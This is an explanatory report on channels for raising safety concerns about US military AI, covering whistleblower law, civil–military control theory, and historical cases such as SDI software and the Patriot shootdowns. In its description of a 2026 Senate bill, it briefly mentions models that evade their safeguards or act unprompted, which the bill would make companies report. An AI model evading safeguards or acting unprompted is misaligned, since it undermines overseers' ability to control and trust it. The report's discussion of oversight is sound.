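# Safety concerns inside military AI programmes and the influence of politics on their priorities

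## Who answers for safety in military AI, and how staff raise concerns

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in imagery, sort intelligence, plan supply, write software and, in some weapons, pick out and follow targets. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, had 378 recorded AI uses in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The best known is Maven, which the department began in 2017. It detects and labels objects in images and video so that commands can locate them and analysts know where to look.

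People inside defence organisations have long had doubts about military AI systems. Testers find that software behaves differently in the field than it did at the contractor's site. Lawyers wonder what a commander knows about a target that a machine proposed. Some of these concerns lead to rules or cancelled programmes, but many change nothing. The quality of the evidence is part of the reason. Politics also seems to matter, since concerns tend to lead to action more often when they suit what the government in power already wants.

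Political alignment means how closely the stated priorities of an official, office or supplier match those of the government in power. It is unrelated to model alignment, which is how reliably an AI model does what its developers and users intend. It also differs from party membership, so a career tester who never votes is politically aligned if she happens to press for what the Secretary of Defense has asked for.

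A match between a concern and a policy proves little by itself, because fear of China's progress, a shortage of staff or the ordinary habits of a large bureaucracy might have produced the same policy. Changes of administration in the United States allow a better comparison, since two different governments consider the same concern on much the same evidence. But that comparison needs a baseline of how the bureaucracy handles a concern when no politician is paying attention.

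### Four things called safety

"Safety" covers at least four separate matters in this field, and people often talk past each other because of it.

Reliability is whether a system works as its makers and users intend, in the conditions where they use it. Model alignment belongs here.

Human control means that people understand the system, direct it and can stop it in time. A person who approves every strike may still have little control, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias).

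Civilians can be harmed even when a model correctly identifies a military truck and an alert officer approves the strike, because neither the identification nor the approval establishes whether a family lives in the house beside it. Civilian harm mitigation refers to the staff, data and procedures meant to prevent, record and learn from such harm.

Finally, supply security is protection from sabotage, theft and supplier interference. An enemy might corrupt a model's training data. A supplier might withdraw its model in the middle of an operation, or restrict it through a usage policy (contractual or published limits on what customers may do with it).

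One person can press hard for one of these aims and be indifferent to another. A programme manager may care a great deal about false detections because they waste missiles, but think little about who lives near the target. A lawyer who spends her career on civilian casualties may never ask who holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The aims can also conflict. When a commercial model refuses a request to help select targets, someone worried about human control may see a useful check, while someone worried about supply security sees a company in another country overruling an officer.

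A Senate bill of October 2026 addresses two of these concerns together. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described the proposal by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. It would cover companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. They would have to report who has access to their models' weights, any sabotage or theft, and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted unprompted. National security incidents would be due within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. Gillibrand argued for the bill as a check on a department deploying powerful technology too casually, and Banks as a defence against insider threats and foreign theft. The text can serve both purposes, so a sponsor who cared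 only about Banks's reasons could support all of it. The bill would not give officers or analysts a new way to raise concerns, because the reports would come from the companies.

### The offices

Six kinds of official share responsibility in the Pentagon, and none holds all of it.

- The programme manager buys or builds a system and answers for its cost, schedule and performance.
- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or AI office, sets department-wide AI policy and promotes adoption.
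- The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or operational test office, judges independently of the armed services whether weapons work in realistic conditions.
- Judge advocates, the uniformed military lawyers, advise commanders on matters that include whether a strike is lawful.
- The inspector general investigates complaints and audits the department with some independence from its leaders.
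- Congressional committees write the laws and budgets that govern all the others, and can demand information from them.

On paper, the AI office is the natural place to take safety concerns, because it oversees Responsible AI. The Pentagon has used that name since 2021 for its approach to making AI lawful, reliable and trustworthy, though it changed the term's official meaning in January 2026. But GAO described a split arrangement in which the office issues guidance and the services and defence agencies carry it out, each with its own Responsible AI lead and whatever staff it chooses to assign. The office also runs a forum where these bodies discuss and resolve Responsible AI problems. GAO recommended that the office define the forum's roles and responsibilities, and how often it meets. Without a settled timetable, someone who brings a concern to the forum may wait a while for an answer.

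### The channels, from the supervisor to the press

Staff raise nearly every concern first with a supervisor in the chain of command, and most of the successful ones are probably resolved within that chain. A commander can stop using a tool the same day, at least within one unit. The programme manager can hold back a release, and the official who authorised the software to run on a military network can revoke that permission. Secrecy is a small obstacle because most of the people involved hold the same clearances, although in tightly restricted programmes an analyst's supervisor may lack access to the details. However, a concern often threatens the schedule of the person who hears it.

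For major programmes, the operational test office reports to the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defence committees. The office has no veto, but the law bars a major weapons programme from moving to full production until the office has delivered its report. Once it has, the Secretary can proceed even if the results are bad. Many AI tools fall outside this rule because software can follow a faster purchasing route on which it does not count as a major programme. The rule then applies only if the test office chooses to bring the system under its oversight. Results that would reveal a weakness to an enemy stay in classified volumes, which cleared officials and committee staff can read but outside experts cannot.

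Lawyers can object at two points. The first is before the Pentagon acquires or fields a new weapon, when its policy requires a legal review. The reviewer asks whether any rule forbids the weapon outright, and whether it is by nature indiscriminate or causes needless suffering. Whether a program that only marks objects on a screen counts as a weapon is debatable. The second point is during operations, when a judge advocate advises on a particular strike. In both cases the lawyer advises and someone else decides. A judge advocate in an operations centre usually has the clearance to see the intelligence on a target, but may still not know how often the model behind it errs.

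An inspector general accepts complaints from almost anyone, including through a hotline, and has investigators cleared to hear classified ones. The office can recommend, but not order, that the department suspend a system. By law, the Secretary may block an inquiry that would involve operational plans or intelligence, but must tell Congress. The Pentagon changed the complaint system in 2025.

Congress has more power than any of these but uses it slowly. A committee can call for a briefing, withhold part of a programme's money until it receives a report, or forbid a use altogether. Members can see classified material by virtue of their office, but their staff need clearances, and only a few leaders are told about the most closely held programmes. For example, a Senate committee asked for a review of the Pentagon's Responsible AI guidance in 2024, and the GAO report was published on October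 14, 2026. By then the department had replaced the policy under review with a new AI strategy, which defines Responsible AI as using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

Professional journals let an officer argue a general case to colleagues, superiors and other subscribers, but readers have no duty to act on it. The author must first clear any official information through a security review. An officer can therefore write that object detectors tend to do badly on unfamiliar ground, but details of where a particular detector fails, and how often, are almost certainly classified. Commissioned officers also commit an offence if they use contemptuous words against the President, the Secretary of Defense or Congress, so they word their criticism carefully.

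Civilians can resign over a safety concern, as can officers who owe no further service, but enlisted members generally cannot leave until their term ends. Resignations by more senior people get more attention. Resigning does not stop the system, however, and the programme loses someone who understood the problem and who remains bound by secrecy after leaving. The historian Richard Kohn has argued that senior officers should not resign in protest, because the threat of resignation turns professional advice into political leverage.

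The last channel is the press, which exposes a concern to adversaries as well as the public. Journalists cannot halt a programme, but they can put pressure on those who can. Secrecy rules restrict this channel the most. Giving classified defence information to a reporter is a crime whatever the motive. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, error or embarrassment, but it gives no defence to a leaker who decides alone that officials have done so.

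### What the law protects

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids reprisal, as long as the report goes to a listed recipient. The list of recipients depends on the speaker's employment, so two people working side by side may have quite different rights.

| Who | Main law | Protected recipients | Who gives a remedy | Principal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
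| Service members | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Chain of command, inspectors general, Congress, defence auditors and investigators | Inspector general investigates; the service's records board and secretary can correct the record | No protection for going to the press; no lawsuit for damages |
| Contractor staff | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Congress, inspectors general, GAO, contract overseers, law enforcement, responsible managers in the company | Inspector general investigates; department orders relief; then a federal court | Intelligence work |
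| Civil servants | 5 U.S.C. 2302 | Almost anyone, if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release | Office of Special Counsel and Merit Systems Protection Board | Excludes staff of intelligence agencies |
| Intelligence staff | 50 U.S.C. 3234 and the 1998 intelligence whistleblower law | Supervisors, inspectors general, the intelligence committees by a set procedure | Officials within the executive branch | No ordinary right to sue |

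Military law also protects service members by making it an offence to threaten or take adverse personnel action against someone with intent to retaliate for a protected communication, as PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §932* sets out. That intent can be hard to prove, particularly when the harm is a lukewarm evaluation.

The intelligence procedure is the most elaborate. An employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general declines to send it on, the employee can still go to the committees after giving notice and getting direction on how to do so securely. The definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Similarly, civil service law does not treat disagreement with a lawful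 policy decision as a disclosure unless the employee reasonably believes that it reveals one of the listed wrongs or dangers.

That exclusion matters a good deal for AI. Whistleblower law protects an employee who reports the fact that a model misses a third of the vehicles far better than one who argues that the model should not be fielded. The argument against fielding it is a view about acceptable risk, and the government in power is entitled to hold a different one.

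Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) made a related point about commercial laboratories in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because what they feared was not yet illegal. Defence staff are slightly better protected, because all the statutes in the table except the 1998 procedure also cover a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Still, it is not illegal for a model to have a poor detection rate, and it is far from clear that "public" safety includes villagers in a foreign war zone.

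Two bills before Congress would fix parts of this for contractors. The Senate passed its version without objection on May 21, 2026. The text in the Congressional Record, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026), would protect contractor staff who refuse an order to break a law or rule connected with the contract. Executive branch officials would have no authority to ask a company to carry out a reprisal. The bill would also remove the exemption for intelligence work, which may be the most useful change for military AI because so much target recognition is intelligence work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) makes most of the same changes but keeps the exemption. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* noted that the two chambers would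 have to settle the difference before a bill could reach the President. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reported that the House took up the Senate's bill on November 30 and the ayes prevailed on a voice vote. Representative Grothman, who had moved the bill, then objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the vote.

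A separate U.S. Senate proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), deals specifically with AI. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. An employee could complain to the Labor Department, go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days, and recover double back pay. On its face, this is broader than anything in the table, because the reported danger need not involve a breach of the law and the proposal mentions national security.

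The bill would very likely protect employees of companies that sell AI to the Pentagon, as long as the disclosure is itself lawful, which rules out giving secrets to people without clearance. It probably would not protect civil servants or service members. It applies to any "person" engaged in commerce who pays someone for work, and does not mention federal agencies or the armed forces. American courts ordinarily presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, also described the bill as written for people inside AI companies. AIWI's suggested amendments would add protection for going public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. They could help a contractor's engineer, but not a service member.

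It may become harder for federal staff to raise concerns. In September 2026 the administration was considering a drastic expansion of nondisclosure agreements across federal agencies, according to *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026). Democrats from Virginia responded with the bill described in that headline. Existing law already requires such agreements to state that they do not override whistleblower rights, but employees who sign them may not read that part.

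### Why people keep quiet anyway

Suppose that the law worked perfectly. Most of the reasons for silence would remain, and they have little to do with who is President.

The promotion system can deter officers from raising safety concerns. Boards compare officers on short written evaluations, competition is close, and officers in the middle ranks usually have to leave if boards pass them over twice. A supervisor can therefore retaliate by leaving a superlative out of an evaluation, which an investigator could not identify as retaliation.

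Postings are also short, commonly two or three years, which gives even honest officers a reason not to report defects. An officer who reports a defect in a model faces delay and bad feeling now, while the benefit comes under a successor. An officer who fields a system on time and moves on before it fails gets the credit, and the successor has to deal with the failure.

Budget rules also discourage delay. Congress grants most operating funds for one year, development funds for two and procurement funds for three, and a programme that doesn't commit its money on time risks a cut. Stopping to retest therefore puts next year's budget at risk as well as this year's schedule. Leaders who want speed add to a pressure that already existed.

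The incentive most particular to AI comes from evaluators' dependence on the programme for information. A tester can test a tank by driving it into a ditch, but to find out where a recognition model fails, she needs correctly labelled imagery, logs of past outputs, the version history and some idea of what the training data contained. The programme office or its contractor holds nearly all of that. An evaluator who has caused them difficulty may wait months for the next data request to be met, so formal independence is worth much less without access to the data.

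These incentives make it harder to show that a particular concern was dropped for political reasons. If a warning about a model goes no further than a programme office, promotion rules and expiring funds may be enough to explain why. Political alignment is the better explanation when similar concerns were treated differently under the same incentives, or when leaders deliberately changed the incentives.

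### Who is entitled to decide

The channels are part of an older argument about how much an officer may resist civilian leaders. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, set out the most widely used framework in *Armed Servants* (2003). He borrowed it from economics, where a principal hires an agent who knows more about the work than the principal does. In Feaver's version, elected civilians are the principal and the armed forces are the agent. The agent can "work", which means doing what the civilians want, or "shirk", which Feaver uses to mean pursuing the military's preferred policy instead, for instance through delay, leaks or inflated estimates of what an option would cost.

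In simplified form, the agent shirks when

$$g > p \times c$$

where *g* is the gain from having its own way, *p* the chance that civilians notice and punish, and *c* the cost of the punishment. The gain grows with the distance between what the two sides want. Civilians can raise *p* by monitoring more closely, but monitoring costs them time and goodwill, so they do more of it when they distrust the military's preferences.

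The framework defines shirking without regard to who is right. A colonel who quietly delays a targeting tool because she thinks it dangerous is shirking, and so is a programme office that hides a bad error rate to get the tool into service. In this framework, the test office, the inspector general and the whistleblower laws all look like ways of raising *p*. Feaver's model also helps explain why politically aligned concerns are passed on easily, since neither side has reason to resist what both want.

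The theory is harder to apply to American officers, though, because they have more than one principal. The President commands them, while Congress funds them and makes their rules. A test report that goes to both helps each of them oversee the armed services, but one sometimes uses it against the other. An administration that weakens a monitoring office loses some of its own information about the armed services, but may think this worthwhile because Congress loses information too.

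Soldiers must refuse plainly unlawful orders. In "Breaking Ranks", a 2010 article in the journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Andrew Milburn, then a lieutenant colonel in the US Marine Corps, argued that officers may also have a duty to disobey some lawful ones. In his view, an officer, like a doctor, belongs to a profession with its own ethic, and has a moral autonomy that no superior can take away. The officer may therefore have a duty to disobey a lawful order that is likely to harm the country, the armed forces or the officer's subordinates, unless the likely benefits clearly outweigh the harm.

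The usual reply, in Feaver's phrase, is that civilians have a right to be wrong. Voters can remove a president who takes foolish risks, but they cannot remove a colonel. An officer's expertise also covers only part of the question. A tester knows the error rate better than any politician but has no special standing to decide how many errors are worth accepting in a war. If each officer may disobey after weighing the harms and benefits, civilian control lasts only as long as officers agree with it. The analogy with doctors is weak here because a republic cannot turn to another army the way a patient can turn to another doctor.

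The reply seems the better argument about disobedience, but it covers less than people sometimes suppose. Both sides want candid advice before a decision and differ only over what is allowed afterwards. A right to be wrong also assumes that somebody with authority has been told the facts and has made a choice. With military AI, often no elected leader had decided to accept a given error rate in a given province, and the person who knew the rate had no good way of telling anyone with the authority to decide.

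### One report, followed

Take an imagery analyst whose unit uses a model to find mobile missile launchers. The contractor trained and tested it mostly on desert, where about one mark in ten was false. The unit now watches forested hills. The analyst checks 200 of the model's marks by hand and finds that 60 are wrong: logging trucks, mostly. That is 30 per cent, give or take about six points for the luck of the sample, so chance will not explain the gap. (The figures are invented, but the kind of failure is a familiar one in machine learning.)

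She has measured only false alarms. To learn how many launchers the model misses, she would have to search the images it left unmarked. If one frame in a thousand contains a launcher, finding 30 would mean looking through about 30,000 frames. At a minute each, that would take 500 hours, which is more time than she has in a shift. She therefore does not know how many launchers the model misses, and these misses are more dangerous than false alarms to troops within range of the missiles.

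Her supervisor can act at once by switching the model off for the hills or having a second person check each mark. He can also accept the risk, since a tool that is right seven times in ten still saves work. Or he can mention the finding to the contractor's engineer on site, who promises to look into it. That is the friendliest option, but the finding is most likely to be lost this way, because nobody has written it down and all three people will have moved on in two years.

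If the analyst does report the 60 errors, her report goes to the programme office, and how she describes them begins to matter. She could accurately call them a reliability problem (the model wastes analysts' time), a civilian protection problem (there are drivers in those trucks) or a matter of combat advantage (the enemy can hide launchers under trees). A programme manager whose leaders have asked for speed and lethality has an easy reason to fund a fix for the third. The analyst probably knows this, so her report can come to reflect political priorities without anyone giving an order. The drivers may well benefit from the fix anyway, but only to the extent that the same change to the model helps it both find launchers and spare trucks. Often it doesn't, since lowering the threshold for marking an object catches more launchers but also flags more trucks.

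The programme manager can order retraining, which requires collecting and labelling pictures of forest. He can sign a waiver accepting the limitation, which at least records for later investigators who accepted it and when. He can also queue the report behind requests for new features. The contractor may be in full compliance if the contract set a standard for desert but not for forest.

If the operational test office oversees the system, it can ask for a trial in the hills and report the result upward. If the tool came in by the faster software route, the office may never have heard of it. A judge advocate reviewing a strike would certainly want to know about the 30 per cent figure, because the law of war obliges commanders to do what is feasible to verify a target. But she receives only a marked image with a confidence score, and she has no reason to ask about the figure unless somebody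 has passed it from the analysts to the operations room.

Beyond this point, what the analyst risks depends on who employs her. If she is an airman, she can take the matter to an inspector general or a member of Congress under section 1034. If she does intelligence work for a contractor, she falls under the exemption that the Senate voted to delete and must rely on the weaker intelligence rules. If she is a civilian at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, ordinary civil service protection does not cover her, and she would use the urgent-concern procedure. In each case an investigator would ask what wrong she is reporting. A model that is worse than expected may not amount to gross mismanagement, but hiding the problem after she reported it in March might. Her complaint therefore becomes much stronger once somebody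 has behaved badly, and by then the model has been in use for some time.

A committee could still take up the concern, ask for a briefing and write a testing requirement into the next defence bill, which might become law in December. The analyst could publish an article on unfamiliar terrain in general, but she could not lawfully publish the 60 errors out of 200, which an enemy could use to work out where to park vehicles to avoid being identified.

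## Missile-defence software, Patriot and independent testing, 1983 to 2011

The imagery analyst's difficulty was that the people who run a programme also hold most of the evidence about it. This problem is older than machine learning. In the early 1980s the armed services tested their own new weapons and reported the results to the officials who were buying them, and many members of Congress had stopped believing the reports.

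### Testers from outside the programme

Congress created the operational test office in September 1983, during President Reagan's military build-up. According to GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), testimony from that June, the Pentagon had too few aerial targets and simulators of enemy electronic warfare, so it was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how well they worked. GAO also worried that pressures within programmes led officials to give test results too little weight.

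David Pryor, an Arkansas Democrat, wrote the law with Republican colleagues in the Senate. In a later speech, *Operational Test and Evaluation*, Pryor (1995) compared the old arrangement to students grading their own exams. The Pentagon's leaders and the defence industry objected vehemently, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, but the bill had support from both parties.

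Under *10 USC 139*, the director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and may take a bad result straight to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's agreement. The President may dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why.

The administration was slow to fill the post, and the first director, John Krings, a former test pilot for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, did not take office until 1985. That August, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun with computerised fire control, after operational tests showed it was little better than the Army's existing weapons.

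In 1995 a House committee tried to repeal the office's charter as part of an effort to shrink the Defense Secretary's staff. Pryor responded with a speech citing praise from Defense Secretaries of both parties. Dick Cheney had credited independent testing with saving more lives in the 1991 Gulf War than almost anything else, and William Perry had called the office the conscience of the acquisition process. Pryor was defending a law he had written, and Cheney's claim was not based on a count of lives saved. The office kept its charter, and its staff was not cut deeply until 2025.

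Even with an independent office, there was still a dispute about how realistic tests had to be, and it came to a head over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle. James Burton, an Air Force colonel on the Secretary of Defense's staff, wanted to fire Soviet weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition. The Army's ballistics laboratory preferred smaller, controlled shots that would improve its computer models of damage. Burton thought the Army's reluctance was dishonest. The laboratory did have a reasonable argument, since everyone knew that a large warhead would wreck a light vehicle, and each wreck was expensive. However, firing at components separately can fail to reveal that a fire in the fuel would spread to the missiles.

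GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) largely supported Burton. GAO found that the Army's first tests had not given a realistic picture of the vehicle's vulnerability, that the test conditions had influenced the outcome, and that the Army's report left out expected casualties. The Air Force ordered Burton to a post in Ohio that spring, and he retired instead. According to a second GAO report on the Bradley, published in November, the Army began a second round of firing in March, then suspended it during a disagreement with the Defense Department. The tests would now end in late 1988. By then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), the Army would have bought 5,000 of the 6,882 vehicles it planned.

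Congress responded that month by ordering more tests of the Bradley and passing a general live-fire testing law, which the National Academies' *The Live Fire Test Legislation* reprints. Much of the law's wording addresses Burton's complaints. A major vehicle or weapon with features to protect its users cannot go beyond low-rate production until testers have fired at it with the munitions it would probably face in combat. It must be "configured for combat", meaning it carries all the flammable and explosive material normally on board. Testers must focus mainly on casualties among the users and finish early enough for designers to correct any flaws the tests reveal.

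The Secretary can waive the tests only by certifying to Congress, before full-scale development begins, that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. An amendment the next year required the Secretary to explain what evaluation would replace the waived tests. The 1986 law also barred the contractor's employees from taking part in operational tests, but the amendment relaxed this ban for employees who would also support the weapon in combat.

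Neither law suited Pentagon leaders who wanted many weapons quickly. But members of Congress who thought the defence budget was too large could vote for the same tests as members who wanted the budget to buy weapons that worked. Banks and Gillibrand could similarly sponsor one bill on AI companies in 2026. Burton's evidence also concerned the deaths of American soldiers, which neither party could easily dismiss.

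### Parnas and the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". It would use sensors and weapons in orbit and on the ground to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Computers would have to run much of the battle, because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes and the last chance to hit a warhead might last 40 seconds.

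In 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) appointed a panel on battle-management computing and paid its members $1,000 a day. One member was David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He resigned on June 28. He told the New York Times (1985) that he had reached his conclusions after the panel's first meeting and that he did not object to weapons development in general.

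The essays that he submitted with his resignation, which Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, published in full, start from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In most physical structures a small change in the load causes a small change in the response, so a bridge that holds ten tonnes and twenty will hold fifteen. A program has an enormous number of distinct states and no such smoothness. It can work at ten and twenty and fail at fifteen because of one condition that nobody foresaw. Engineers therefore rely on extensive testing and on experience with similar systems. Parnas argued that SDI would have neither:

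1. To recognise missiles and tell warheads from decoys, programmers must assume how both behave. The enemy would design them, and could change some of their characteristics on the day of battle.
2. An attack would also disable sensors, weapons and communication links in combinations that nobody could predict. Software copes with damage when past experience shows which parts are likely to fail, the failures are rare and unrelated, there is spare capacity, and a missed deadline does no lasting harm. None of this would be true of SDI.
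3. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a war. Even minor changes to aircraft software require ground and flight tests, and faults still appear in combat.
4. Nobody could repair it in use. The Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear attack would be over too quickly for that.

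Parnas concluded that the government would never have good grounds for trusting the system. This is a weaker claim than saying the software would fail, but it was enough to defeat Reagan's purpose, because a country that cannot tell whether its missile defence works still has to fear the missiles.

Parnas did not expect artificial intelligence to help. In 1985 the term often meant expert systems, which were programs built from specialists' rules of thumb. He trusted these even less than ordinary software, because their developers added a rule whenever the existing ones failed, which made the programs' behaviour hard to predict. He also doubted that there were specialists to learn from, since it was unclear whether anyone could reliably tell a warhead from decoys in flight.

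*Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas answered that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for an unknown attack. Researchers have since verified programs far larger than the verified programs he knew of, which had fewer than 500 lines, but a proof still depends on the specification.

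The remaining panel members became known as the Eastport Study Group. Their reply, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), concluded that the software could be built with technology that could be developed in the next several years, provided that SDI changed its design. The contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an accessory costing less than five per cent of the total. The panel thought the contractors' designs probably could not be built. It proposed small battle groups that would choose most of their own targets under a loose chain of command. In its simulations of the first minutes of an attack, weapons that chose targets independently needed only about 20 per cent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones.

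This design would also make testing easier. The panel conceded that the software would contain errors and that nobody could run a full-scale test short of war. But it argued that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles, which people trusted because each worked independently. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can assume that about 80 per cent of the force will too.

The inference is sound if failures are independent. If each of 400 orbiting platforms has an 80 per cent chance of working, about 320 will work, give or take eight. But if all 400 run a program with the same flaw, and only a real attack triggers it, almost none may work, and successful peacetime trials do not show how likely that is. The panel hoped that different suppliers would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar idea in 1986 by having 27 programmers separately write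 software for a simple missile-interception problem. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain. Decentralisation therefore reduces the damage from local errors but gives much less protection against a mistaken assumption that every battle group shares, such as one about what a decoy looks like.

The two sides were also judging different systems. Parnas held SDI to Reagan's promise. Eastport expected a 1990s defence to be less than near-perfect but to intercept enough warheads to leave Soviet planners unsure of success. Even an unreliable defence can do that, because the attacker cannot count on it failing. Parnas had the better argument about the promise made to the public, but Eastport's plan for a more modest system was reasonable. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, judged that the system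 had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in war.

Parnas also described why the work continued. People told him that they knew the software could not be built, but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. He wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if the project continued, and that the SDI office was too busy advocating the programme to judge the research. This is one man's account of his colleagues, and the panel members' interests do not make their report wrong. The panel did criticise the contractors harshly, but it also recommended that the office hire leading researchers as independent contractors to help manage the work.

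The panel's instructions also mattered, because the office had asked it to devise a response to the computing problem, which assumed that a response was possible. In the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, colleagues of Parnas called him hasty because the panel's purpose was to explore problems and try to solve them. The President had already announced the goal on television, so an adviser who called it unattainable, instead of proposing a better design, was challenging a decision already made.

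The resignation drew wide press coverage, and Parnas debated the Eastport member Charles Seitz at MIT. Bowyer (2002) later adapted their exchange for teaching computing ethics. The programme continued, though Congress gave it less money than Reagan requested. It shrank after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Clinton administration ended it under that name in 1993, and nobody ever built the system that Parnas and Eastport had argued about.

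### Patriot in 2003

The Army did field a smaller automated defence, Patriot, first deployed in January 1984. It fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Because Patriot works lower down, in air crowded with friendly aircraft, the Army told crews in its first guidance not to use automatic mode.

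In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for manual control. The Army was proud of the results, although outside scientists disputed them. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought the Army was heading for trouble. In 1992 he wrote a paper on how people supervise automation, and urged those developing the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode. He failed to persuade them and moved to other projects. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

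In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. In the first case, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. Commanders then kept launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. In the second case, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered launchers to be made ready. He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor found and destroyed a US Navy F-18 instead.

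The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, saying it had engaged all nine threatening Iraqi missiles and probably destroyed them all. The board attributed the friendly-fire incidents to several failures. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries received little information from other radars. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile.

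Those numbers help to explain why the crews' trust was misplaced. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so a crew could watch friendly aircraft for weeks without seeing a serious mistake. Crews formed their trust during those weeks but relied on it when Patriot fired. By Hawley's count, two of the system's 11 engagements against supposed ballistic missiles, nearly one in five, hit friendly aircraft.

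### How monitoring wears away the skill to intervene

Automation bias has several causes, and inattention is the best known. In experiments that the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Michael Vane, the general who asked for help after the Patriot shootdowns, described the crews' day as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom and one minute of panic. He wanted to know how to produce vigilance at the right time. Hawley answered that nobody can expect vigilance from people who monitor a machine for long periods.

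Even an attentive operator monitoring a machine gradually checks it less. Each check takes effort and nearly always confirms that the machine was right, so skipping it seems reasonable. The operator then loses track of what is in the sky. Directing each engagement requires knowing where the friendly aircraft are, but an operator who only supervises can manage without knowing until something goes wrong, and must then work it out in seconds.

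Skill also fades over months and years. Operators learn to judge doubtful radar tracks by judging many of them, and automatic mode takes away that practice. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people, so operators face the hardest cases with little practice. Simulators help only partly, because extreme situations are difficult to train for. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the crew has formal authority to stop it.

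More human control is not always safer. Hawley supported automatic operation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who insisted on checking each target. He wanted crews experienced enough to know when to trust the system.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The Army later added oversight to its firing decisions, accepted that the system could be wrong, and taught crews how to question its classifications using cases like those of 2003. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. As of 2017, similar errors still occurred in operational tests when events did not follow the script.

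Hawley's account is partly about his own vindication, although a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley admitted that his field can predict the kinds of error people will make far better than when or how often they will make them. In 1992 the Army was therefore weighing a risk of uncertain timing against what it regarded as a victory.

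### Statute, resignation and accident

Hawley's warning had no effect under three presidents, and there is no sign that any of them cared which mode Patriot used. Satisfaction with the last war and the Army's routine job rotations are enough to explain the neglect. The shootdowns drew a quick response because the Air Force could restrict the batteries by order. Giving crews more experience would have required the Army to change how it manages careers, and it did not do so even after two accidents.

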